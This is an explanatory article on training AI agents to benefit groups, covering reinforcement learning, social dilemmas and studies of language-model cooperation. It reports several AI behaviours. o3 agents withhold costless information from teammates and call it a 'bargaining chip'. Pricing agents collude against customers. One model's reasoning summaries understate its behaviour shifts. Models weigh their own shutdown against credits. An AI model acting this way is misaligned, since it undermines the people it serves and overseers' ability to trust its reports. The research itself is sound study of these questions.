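# Training AI Agents to Act for the Benefit of Large Groups

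## What does it mean to train an agent to act for a large group?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes a situation, chooses actions and can learn from their results. Developers usually train an agent to do a task well for one user. Research on group benefit instead aims to train agents whose actions leave a whole group better off, whether the group consists of other agents, people or both. This research draws on machine learning, game theory and economics, and since about 2020 much of it has been called cooperative AI.

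Training agents to act for a large group has become a practical concern because agents now deal with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from one model serving one user towards settings with many systems and many people. The goals of a single model and its user were mostly aligned, but in these newer settings interests often partly conflict. How an agent behaves there depends heavily on its training environment and reward.

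### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which in modern systems is a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher reward more likely, and the cycle repeats.

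Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the standard formal version. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

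where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away carries about 35 per cent of its face value, so a harm that arrives late, such as an exhausted fishery, may weigh little in what the agent learns.

Language models fit the same scheme. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model as the policy. The model reads the text so far and produces more text, and a second model scores the finished response. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as the foundation of today's reasoning models. A toy agent on a grid and a commercial assistant therefore both learn to increase a number that someone else defined.

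With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. Each agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ and its own reward function Rᵢ(s, **a**), where **a** is the joint action, the list of all the agents' actions. The next state also depends on the joint action. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Three robots with six possible moves each have 216 joint actions, and ten such robots have about 60 million.

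A deeper difficulty is that the other agents are learning too. As they revise their policies, the same action in the same state starts to produce different results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, illustrates this with two friends who want to go to a concert together, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go together, the one whose favorite is playing gets a reward of 2 and the other gets 1. If they split up, both get 0. If the Bach lover always goes to Bach, the Stravinsky lover does best by going there too. But if the Bach lover is still learning, the Stravinsky lover can do better by always choosing Stravinsky, because the Bach lover then never gets a reward at Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky.

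*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that mainstream AI development leaves out how others react to a system. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, refine it against a frozen reward model and test it on fixed benchmarks. None of these reacts to the system, but people, institutions and other algorithms do once it is in use. In the paper's invented example, three restaurant-booking agents learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own agents respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants, although every agent did its task well. The paper argues a position and doesn't report an experiment, but it draws on some evidence, including work in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

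### When interests oppose, agree or mix

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one agent's gain is another's loss. If group welfare means the sum of everyone's payoffs, it is always zero, so no agent can benefit the group as a whole. In a fully cooperative game, every agent receives the same reward. The agents still have to coordinate, and the shared reward does not show how much each one contributed, a problem known as credit assignment. Mixed-motive games cover everything in between. Each agent has its own reward, and these rewards partly align and partly conflict.

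Du and colleagues use football to explain the difference. Players who care only about winning are in a fully cooperative game with their teammates. If each player is also paid a bonus per goal, the game becomes mixed, since a forward may now shoot when a pass would have served the team better. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, each player has an incentive to do something that ruins the team.

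That last case is a social dilemma, in which each member does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. In the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A two-player game of this type is a social dilemma only if mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (3 against 1), cooperating alone (3 against 0), and an even chance of being the only defector or the only cooperator (3 against an average of 2). Players must also have some reason to defect, such as greed (defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 3) or fear (defecting against a defector earns 1 instead of 0).

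The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both fear and greed, but some dilemmas involve only fear. In those, an agent that can count on its partner to cooperate has no reason to defect, so reassurance may be enough. Greed needs a stronger remedy, because a greedy agent gains by defecting even when it knows its partner will cooperate.

Cooperating in a simulated world takes more than a single action. Leaving enough fish in a pond, for example, takes a long series of movements, so an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Researchers therefore classify whole policies as cooperative or defecting, run them against each other many times, and check whether the average long-run rewards meet the conditions above. If they do, the world is a sequential social dilemma.

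### The public goods game

For groups of more than two, the usual model is the public goods game. Players pay into a pool, and the rules multiply the pool and share it equally among all, including those who paid nothing. Take 4 players with 1 unit each and a multiplier of 1.6. A player who contributes an amount c ends up with

payoff = 1 − c + (1.6 ÷ 4) × (sum of all four contributions).

If all four contribute their unit, the pool grows from 4 to 6.4 and each gets 1.6. If all four keep their unit, each has 1. If three contribute and one keeps its unit, the pool grows from 3 to 4.8 and each of the four gets 1.2. The free-rider, which benefits from the pool without contributing to it, also has the unit it kept, for a total of 2.2.

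| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

In every row, a player gets 0.6 more by keeping a unit than by contributing it. A contributed unit returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Since this holds whatever the others do, the only Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone) is for everybody to keep. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* states more generally that the dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players. It also points out that if strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population, contributors eventually disappear from it. Trial and error also favours keeping, because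 an agent whose reward is its own payoff gets 0.6 more from keeping whenever it tries both actions against the same behaviour by the others.

People play this game in laboratories, usually with 20 units each. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, which used volunteers from a German university, each player earned 32 units if everyone contributed fully, while a lone free-rider would earn 44 and leave the other three with 24. Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, had groups of four Americans play ten rounds with the same numbers, and contributions fell over those rounds. In ten further rounds, players could give up 1 point to take 3 from another player, which restored and sustained cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) puts language-model agents in the same position.

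The problem is harder in larger groups. If 100 agents play with the same multiplier of 1.6, full contribution still gives everyone 1.6, but a unit in the pool now returns only 0.016 to the agent who contributed it. Du and colleagues use the term minimum viable coalition for the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if nobody cooperated. That number is 3 in a group of 4 and 63 in a group of 100, so an agent in the larger group needs many more others to cooperate with it.

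### Four meanings of cooperation

People would ordinarily say that an agent cooperates when it contributes its unit to the shared pool. "Cooperation" can mean at least four things, though, and a training method can produce one of them without the others.

Coordination is the least morally demanding. The agents share an aim and have to fit their actions together, like two robots carrying a table. Reciprocity means cooperating with those who cooperate and ceasing to cooperate with those who don't. It is compatible with complete self-interest, provided the agents meet again or others learn how they behaved.

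Clavien and Chapuisat (2013), in *Altruism across disciplines*, call an act behaviourally altruistic if it benefits others but leaves the agent with a loss it has no foreseeable way to recover. Contributing in a single anonymous round of the public goods game qualifies, and an observer who knows the payoffs can tell that it does without any theory of the agent's inner workings.

Caring about others' welfare is a matter of motive. Clavien and Chapuisat use the term psychological altruism only for actions motivated solely by the goal of improving others' welfare. They doubt that anyone will ever settle whether humans are capable of it, because hidden selfish motives are so hard to rule out. They also define a less strict notion, a preference for others' interests even when acting on it leaves oneself somewhat worse off, which may come from empathy or a wish to uphold a norm. This second notion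 is more useful for artificial agents. An agent meets it if others' results matter to its choices in their own right, apart from anything the agent might get back later.

### Training observes only behaviour

A training algorithm has access to an agent's actions and their consequences. Two policies that act identically in every training situation therefore earn identical rewards, whatever produces the actions, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one. They may still act differently in new situations. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, give the example of an agent that helps a copy of itself. If the copy's reward later conflicts with its own, the agent should keep helping if it acts out of concern for its group, but stop if it helped only because the two shared goals.

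Perrault and Wilder tested three language models in a fictional economy. Each model instance earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. It chose between packages that set how much it and another model would earn. The researchers varied how they described the other model, and whether future partners would learn about the decisions. If an agent is more generous when future partners will learn what it chose, it is generous partly to improve its reputation.

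Under the baseline conditions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the credits of nearly all its partner models as much weight as its own, and making its actions public changed little. GPT 5.6 Sol gave equal weight only to partners that could be considered close to it, such as a copy or a model with similar goals, and it was more generous when its actions were public. GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture. Fable and Sol could therefore treat a copy of themselves equally well for partly different reasons. Sol also often accepted its own shutdown in return for 10,000 credits to a "continuation" of itself, but almost never when the recipient was called a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise the same.

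These results are probably better evidence about the method than about the models' lasting characters. Perrault and Wilder stress that current models readily change their behaviour when the framing changes, and GLM 5.3 mentioned the possibility of a test or simulation in 19 per cent of baseline responses. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly, because several of GPT 5.6 Sol's shifts in behaviour were understated in its reasoning summaries or almost absent from them. Written reasoning is also output, so a trainer who scores it is still scoring behaviour.

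### Where a designer can intervene

A designer who wants agents to serve the group can change the agents' environment, their partners, their reward, or the payments and rules between them. The 4-player game gives a simple example of each.

The environment affects which actions benefit an agent. If the multiplier rises from 1.6 to 4.4, each contributed unit returns 1.1 to the player who contributed it, so a purely selfish agent contributes. In richer simulations, designers can change how scarce resources are or how easily agents can see what others do. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this kind of work, environment design, from mechanism design, which sets the rules of the game to produce a desired outcome. The distinction is not always sharp, since changing a multiplier could count as either.

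An agent learns partly from how its partners behave. Suppose the same four agents meet repeatedly, and three of them contribute until someone free-rides, then never contribute again. The fourth agent gains 0.6 once by free-riding and loses 0.6 in every later round. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention* proposes steering a single agent so that its changed behaviour alters the conditions under which the rest learn. The choice of partners also affects what an agent can do later. Du and colleagues regard exposure to sufficiently diverse behaviour as a core challenge in preparing agents to cooperate with strangers.

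The most direct way to train an agent to act for a group is to change its reward. If each agent's reward is the group's total payoff, contributing a unit raises that reward by 0.6, where before it lowered the contributor's reward by 0.6. A milder option is to add a term to the agent's own payoff that depends on what others receive. Either way, someone must decide how to measure the group's welfare, and maximising the sum can favour a different policy from maximising the welfare of the worst-off member. After training, the agent usually acts on its learned policy without receiving the reward.

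Payments and rules between agents change which actions best serve the agents' goals, without changing the goals themselves. For example, a fine of 0.7 for keeping one's unit is enough to make a selfish player contribute. Other mechanisms let agents sign contracts or give each other part of their reward. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde recommends this approach for open platforms, where the designer may have no control over the agents that join. His experiments with six language models scored outcomes from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The average score was 0.072 without any mechanism and 0.801 when agents could agree on contracts.

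The choice between these levers affects how the agent behaves after training. An agent that contributes only to avoid a fine has no reason to continue once the fine is gone. If its reward instead taught it to contribute unconditionally, it may keep contributing without a fine, but among three free-riders it will then get 0.4 while they get 1.4 each.

### The agents and the people they serve

In the public goods game, the players are also the beneficiaries, so the sum of their payoffs measures how well the group does. Outside such games, an agent usually acts on someone's behalf, and the people whose welfare is at stake may not be players.

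*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows how badly agents that pursue their own payoffs can serve the public. In its example, two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The lower level determines the quality of the service, which is all the public cares about. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own level is the lower one, or plus 2 if the levels are equal. If both choose 7, each earns 9. One agent can then drop to 6 and earn 10, leaving the other with 6. The other can respond by dropping to 5 and earning 9. This undercutting continues until both choose 0, the game's only equilibrium, where each agent earns 2 and the service has zero quality. Typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff would end up there too. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' interests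 arbitrarily close to the public's without changing this result.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even agents perfectly loyal to their own users will come into conflict if those users' interests diverge. Still, the Cooperative AI Foundation, in its course, expects most people and companies to prefer an assistant that puts them first over one that always puts the common good first.

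Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the group. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean cooperation in settings where people want competition, such as markets. If several sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, a measure of group welfare that covers only those agents will go up, even though customers pay more.

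## What do agents learn when each is rewarded only for its own results?

Developers usually reward an agent only for its own results. Such an agent can still learn to help or attack others if that raises its own reward. Which it learns depends on its environment. Small simulations show this most clearly, because researchers can change one feature of the environment at a time.

### Apples and wolves

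In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two simulated worlds, Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself while its rival is gone.

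The agents learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it adjusts its estimate Q:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket contains the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, a′. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. Only the agent's own reward enters the formula. The other agent affects the estimate only by changing what happens next, as a wall or an apple does.

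Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

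When the researchers played peaceful policies against aggressive ones, most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one gets long spells alone with the apples, which creates greed. Two aggressive agents keep knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none, which creates fear.

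In Wolfpack, the two agents are wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and each wolf can receive more for a joint capture than for a lone one. Raising the reward for joint capture or widening that distance made the wolves capture the prey together more often. They learned either to find each other first and then hunt side by side, or to have one wolf find the prey and wait for its partner.

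In both worlds, each agent used the same learning algorithm to maximise its own reward, so the changes in aggression and cooperation must come from the settings the researchers varied. This is strong causal evidence, but only for pairs of simple agents.

More capable agents were not consistently more or less cooperative. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network helps agents with the harder skill in each game. In Gathering, agents with larger networks were more aggressive at every level of scarcity, as Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers. A larger store of past experience reduced defection in both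 games, helping agents dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack.

### Patience can favour either side

Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor γ, which care more about future rewards, defected more readily in both worlds. In Gathering, firing at a rival takes time that an agent could spend collecting apples, and the benefit comes only later, so a patient agent is more willing to give up that time. The effect disappeared when apples were very abundant, because they grew back faster than one agent could collect them and removing the rival gained nothing.

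*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics to identify worlds in which patience has the reverse effect. It starts with the donation game, in which each of two players can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. If b = 5 and c = 1, a player in a single round always saves 1 by giving nothing, so the only equilibrium is both giving nothing, or mutual defection.

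Now let the same two agents meet repeatedly and remember the previous round. Suppose both cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice, and defect after any round in which their choices differed. Game theorists call this strategy win-stay, lose-shift. If both keep cooperating, each earns b − c in every round. If one defects once, it earns b in that round. Both then defect and earn 0 in the next round, after which both return to cooperating. From the third round on, the two paths are identical, so cooperating is better when

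(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b, which means γ > c ÷ (b − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, the discount factor must exceed 0.25. Geng and colleagues proved that a pattern of behaviour is stable under two standard learning algorithms if it passes this kind of test in every situation, meaning that the prescribed action brings each agent strictly more discounted reward than any alternative.

The environment can also discourage defection. In another version of the game, cooperating gives the partner 5 while the environment is productive but only 2 once it has degraded. Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and mutual cooperation restores it. An agent that defects once earns 5 and then 1, while one that keeps cooperating earns 4 in both rounds. Cooperation is therefore stable if 4 + 4γ > 5 + γ, or γ > 1/3, without any agent having to remember or punish defections. With reputations, the corresponding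 condition is γq > c ÷ b, where q is the probability that a partner knows the agent's reputation. In the group version, where defectors can degrade a shared environment, the condition for stable cooperation becomes harder to meet as groups grow.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the delayed consequences differ. In Gathering, an agent later gets time alone with the apples, while in the worlds of Geng and colleagues it later faces a partner's retaliation, a bad reputation or a poorer environment. A designer who wants patience to support cooperation therefore has to make sure that an agent eventually suffers from the harm it does.

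A stable pattern is also of little use if learners never reach it. In most of the simulations, the agents began by defecting, which was itself stable, but still moved to cooperation. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the small samples the agents learned from. Smaller samples make each update noisier, and the noise can push agents from one stable pattern to another. In a game where the reward was 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and both were stable, agents switched to cooperation sooner when each update used fewer samples.

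Agents sometimes learn to cooperate only because they explore too little to discover that defecting is better. In the single-round game with b = 2 and c = 1, defecting always earns a higher reward, but agents can still settle into cooperating most of the time if they start with optimistic estimates and try random actions less than about 29 per cent of the time. This effect disappears with more exploration, so cooperation seen after a short training run, or one with little exploration, may not last if training continues.

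### When language models see more of the past

Developers usually reward a language model for its own answer to one user, regardless of what happens to other agents. They first train a base model to predict text. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then reward answers that people prefer or that a scoring system rates highly. If researchers instead reward a language model with its own payoff in a social dilemma, ordinary reinforcement learning makes it greedy. The effect of general post-training is less obvious.

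Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined this in *COOPSHIFT* with seven families of openly available models. For each family they took three checkpoints, or saved versions: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after preference or reward training. The 21 checkpoints are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The checkpoints played seven games. Three were the public goods game, a three-player donation game, and a resource game in which players choose to take a little or a lot. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but every volunteer gives up part of their payoff. In the Assurance game, players either join a project that succeeds only if enough others join, or take a safe payoff. The Trust game has an investor and two trustees who can return money or keep it. Players in these six games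 choose between two actions, and the average cooperation rates below cover these six. In the seventh, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a sum of money, and whoever names the lower sum earns a bonus.

Copies of the same checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one and set long-run points as the goal. The copies could see the last 2 rounds in one set of games and the last 40 in the other. Together, the games covered 84 combinations of payoffs and group sizes.

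Cooperation mostly fell when agents could see a longer record of past rounds, even though such a record could help them recognise reliable partners. Liu and colleagues call this effect the memory curse. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40.

| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
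|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

Most of the extra decline appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which added 6.9 points on average. The later stage added another 2.8, with a margin of error that includes zero. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and only teaches the model to reproduce examples, so training on individual reward can't be the whole cause. The pattern also varied by model family, since InternLM2's base model had the largest decline of its three checkpoints, and in OLMo preference training undid part of the effect of fine-tuning.

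Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as one possible explanation. One copy stops cooperating after its partner defects, its partner sees this and does the same, and neither readily starts again. They also gave checkpoints the same records of past public goods games and asked for a single decision. When the prompt said that more rounds were likely, showing the record lowered contributions by about 16 points after fine-tuning and 22 points after preference or reward training. When the prompt said that this was the final round, the declines were still about 16 and 12 points, respectively. In a final round, a player earns more by keeping its unit, whatever happened before, so a pure payoff maximiser would ignore the record. These models seem to react to past behaviour even when this has no strategic value.

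Base models also cooperated more overall. With 40 visible rounds, they contributed in 57 to 60 per cent of public goods decisions, depending on the payoffs, compared with 31 to 43 per cent for models from later training stages. The gap was wider in the donation game, where base models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time and post-trained models 9 to 16 per cent. Contribution rates determine average earnings in these two games, so groups of post-trained models also earned less.

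Part of the apparent loss of cooperation after post-training may be models starting to take account of the payoffs. The base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu contributed in 98 to 100 per cent of public goods decisions, whether each contributed unit returned 0.8 or only 0.4 to its contributor. A model that picks the same option almost every time, whatever the incentives, is probably not responding to the game at all, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the base models were generous and post-training corrupted them. When the return fell from 0.8 to 0.4, post-trained models' contributions fell by about 10 points on average, compared with 3 points for base models.

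Preference or reward training also had mixed effects on cooperation. In the public goods game, it raised Zephyr's contributions from 52–57 per cent to 84–91 per cent. Reinforcement learning cut contributions by DeepSeekMath, a model family built for mathematics, from about 36 per cent to about 4 per cent. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron through seven stages of training. All six later checkpoints had a larger history-related decline in cooperation than the base model, but one round of reinforcement learning, aimed at following instructions, raised cooperation with both short and long histories.

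Tests of a single decision would have missed much of this. When asked for a single choice in the public goods game, models given preference or reward training contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than fine-tuned models. Over 200 rounds, with 40 visible, they contributed 0.8 points less often. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, their cooperation rate went from 2.7 points above that of fine-tuned models to 7.3 points below, and the shift was in the same direction in all seven model families.

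The main strength of this design is that it compares each model family with its own earlier checkpoints, which largely share an architecture and initial training text. Models from different companies may differ in both. The design still can't show which part of post-training matters, because the example answers, the scoring and the amount of training all varied between families. Every player was also a copy of the same checkpoint, so moving to a later stage changed a model's partners as well as the model itself. The results may not hold for much larger models or for groups that mix different models.

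### Different developers, different habits

Commercial models also vary widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. The average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games that required matching a partner's choice or reasoning several steps ahead.

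Cooperation rates also changed between generations, in opposite directions at different companies. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell about eightfold, from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini. Affonso describes the decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller line of models. Among Google's "Flash" models, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 in Gemini 3. OpenAI's larger models followed no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent.

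Replacing a model with its successor could therefore produce an agent that treats others quite differently, so each new version is worth testing, even though the study doesn't show what changed in training.

The large and small models are harder to compare because they faced different opponents. The nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, and played each combination once. The 16 smaller models also played against each other and against themselves, with five repetitions. Many models cooperate mainly when their opponent has just cooperated, so their average cooperation rate depends on which opponents they face.

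Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 show how much partners' behaviour can affect a model's cooperation rate. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1 per cent after a partner defected, while Opus's rates were 92.8 and 4.5 per cent. Haiku's partners had cooperated in half of the preceding rounds, and Opus's in 72 per cent. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, Haiku's own rates imply about 51 per cent cooperation after the first round instead of 37, and the gap between the two models would shrink from about 31 points to about 17. This correction is rough, since a model that cooperates more also draws more cooperation from its partners, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent difference in character comes from how often the models' partners cooperated.

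The final round is more revealing than the average because the prompts specified ten rounds, so no agent could punish a defection in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 56.9 per cent. The first two models behaved as though they had cooperated for the sake of later rounds. Opus may place some value on cooperation itself, or, as Affonso concedes, it may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

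Affonso concludes that a company's training process largely shapes how cooperative its models are. That is plausible, since the four larger Anthropic models all fell between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. But developers also differ in other ways, including their data, model sizes and post-training methods. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's use of written principles in training may explain the consistency of its models, but acknowledges that observational data can't establish this. The models are also no longer current.

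### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all these dilemmas, an agent that cooperates gives something up or takes a risk. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied a setting where cooperating required neither. They put ten copies of a model in a group and gave each copy some of 100 pieces of information. Every copy always had two tasks to complete, and each task required four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Copies could request and send pieces without limit or penalty, and they kept the pieces they sent.

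In the game, an agent earned $10,000 for each completed task it submitted. Sending information to others did not change the sender's earnings, but the instructions told every agent to cooperate to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The best policy was to ask for everything needed, send whatever others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it was ready. A simple program following this policy completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

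None of the eight models came close to that number in every respect, and some did very badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of it and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50 per cent. Performance was almost unrelated to general capability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots, but a test of only eight models could easily miss a real relationship.

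A group can fail because its members won't help or because they are bad at the job. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, a model only needed to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. When the system made every request, the model's main job was to send what others needed. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the best possible result.

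| Model | Normal play | Requests answered automatically | Requests made automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |

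The clearest result is that o3 could do its own tasks almost perfectly when help was guaranteed, but groups of o3 agents failed when they depended on each other to send information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually sent what others needed but was poor at obtaining and using information itself.

The models' written reasoning supports this reading for o3. It explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 per cent of its private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in none of theirs. One o3 agent seems to have treated the shared project as a negotiation. It wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market or trading.

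The evidence for o3-mini is less clear. In normal play it answered about 95 per cent of requests with correct information, which does not suggest it was unwilling to help. Its group did much worse when the system made the requests, but the number or form of these automatic requests may have caused some of the decline, so the low score is weaker evidence of withholding than it first appears.

Yadav and colleagues then offered agents $1,000 for each piece of correct information they sent. Groups of o3 agents nearly tripled their output, from 34 tasks to about 100. GPT-5-mini improved by 75 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 by 47 per cent. The two models that already cooperated well barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 5 per cent. Each payment was only a tenth of a task's value, but a task needed four pieces, so the senders together could earn up to $4,000 for every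 $10,000 task.

Clearer instructions also helped. When the prompt spelled out the best policy, GPT-5-mini doubled its output, a larger gain than it made from the payments. Output from o3 rose by 83 per cent, much less than with payments. Some withholding may therefore occur because agents fail to work out what "cooperate" requires. Hiding other agents' earnings, system messages and agents' own earlier notes raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent. The increase is consistent with a habit of competing against agents whose earnings are visible, while the decrease suggests that some agents used the hidden information to coordinate.

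The researchers changed the payments and instructions while keeping the model fixed, so the experiment gives good evidence that these changes affect behaviour. It gives much weaker evidence about training, because the $1,000 payments existed only in the prompt and never served as a training reward. Even so, o3 responded more to a promise of personal income than to explicit directions for helping the group. Training on individual results could produce such a habit, but so could the many examples of bargaining in human writing. A direct test would train two copies of one model on this task, rewarding one for its own revenue and the other for the group's, and then compare how often each sends what others need.

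## What happens if every agent is paid the group's total?

A team reward gives every agent the same number, computed from the whole group's results. In the public goods game, this removes the reason to free-ride, because an agent that keeps a unit now lowers its own reward.

Agents with a shared reward can still get stuck. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift a table, lose 10 if only one lifts and the table falls, and earn 0 if neither tries. Lifting together is best, but while neither lifts, either robot would lower the team's reward by starting alone. Credit assignment also gets harder as the group grows, because the total depends on more actions.

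### How noise grows with the group

Suppose one agent in a group of n takes an action that changes the group's total by d. The other n − 1 agents are also trying different actions, and each adds independent noise to the total with variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean). Because the noise is independent, these variances add up to (n − 1)s², all of it unrelated to this agent's action.

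To estimate d, compare the average total over m rounds in which the agent takes the action with the average over m rounds in which it doesn't. Each average has a variance of (n − 1)s² ÷ m, and the difference between them has twice that. The effect stands out once d is about two standard errors, or twice the square root of that variance:

d ≥ 2 √(2(n − 1)s² ÷ m), which means m ≥ 8(n − 1)s² ÷ d².

The 8 depends on how much certainty one wants. The rest of the expression shows that the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of other agents.

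In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, a contributed unit adds 0.6 to the total in a group of any size. If each of the other agents contributes at random half the time, the variance each adds to the total, s², is 0.09. In a group of 5, an agent needs about 8 rounds of contributing and 8 of not contributing to see that contributing helps. In a group of 1,000, it needs about 2,000 of each.

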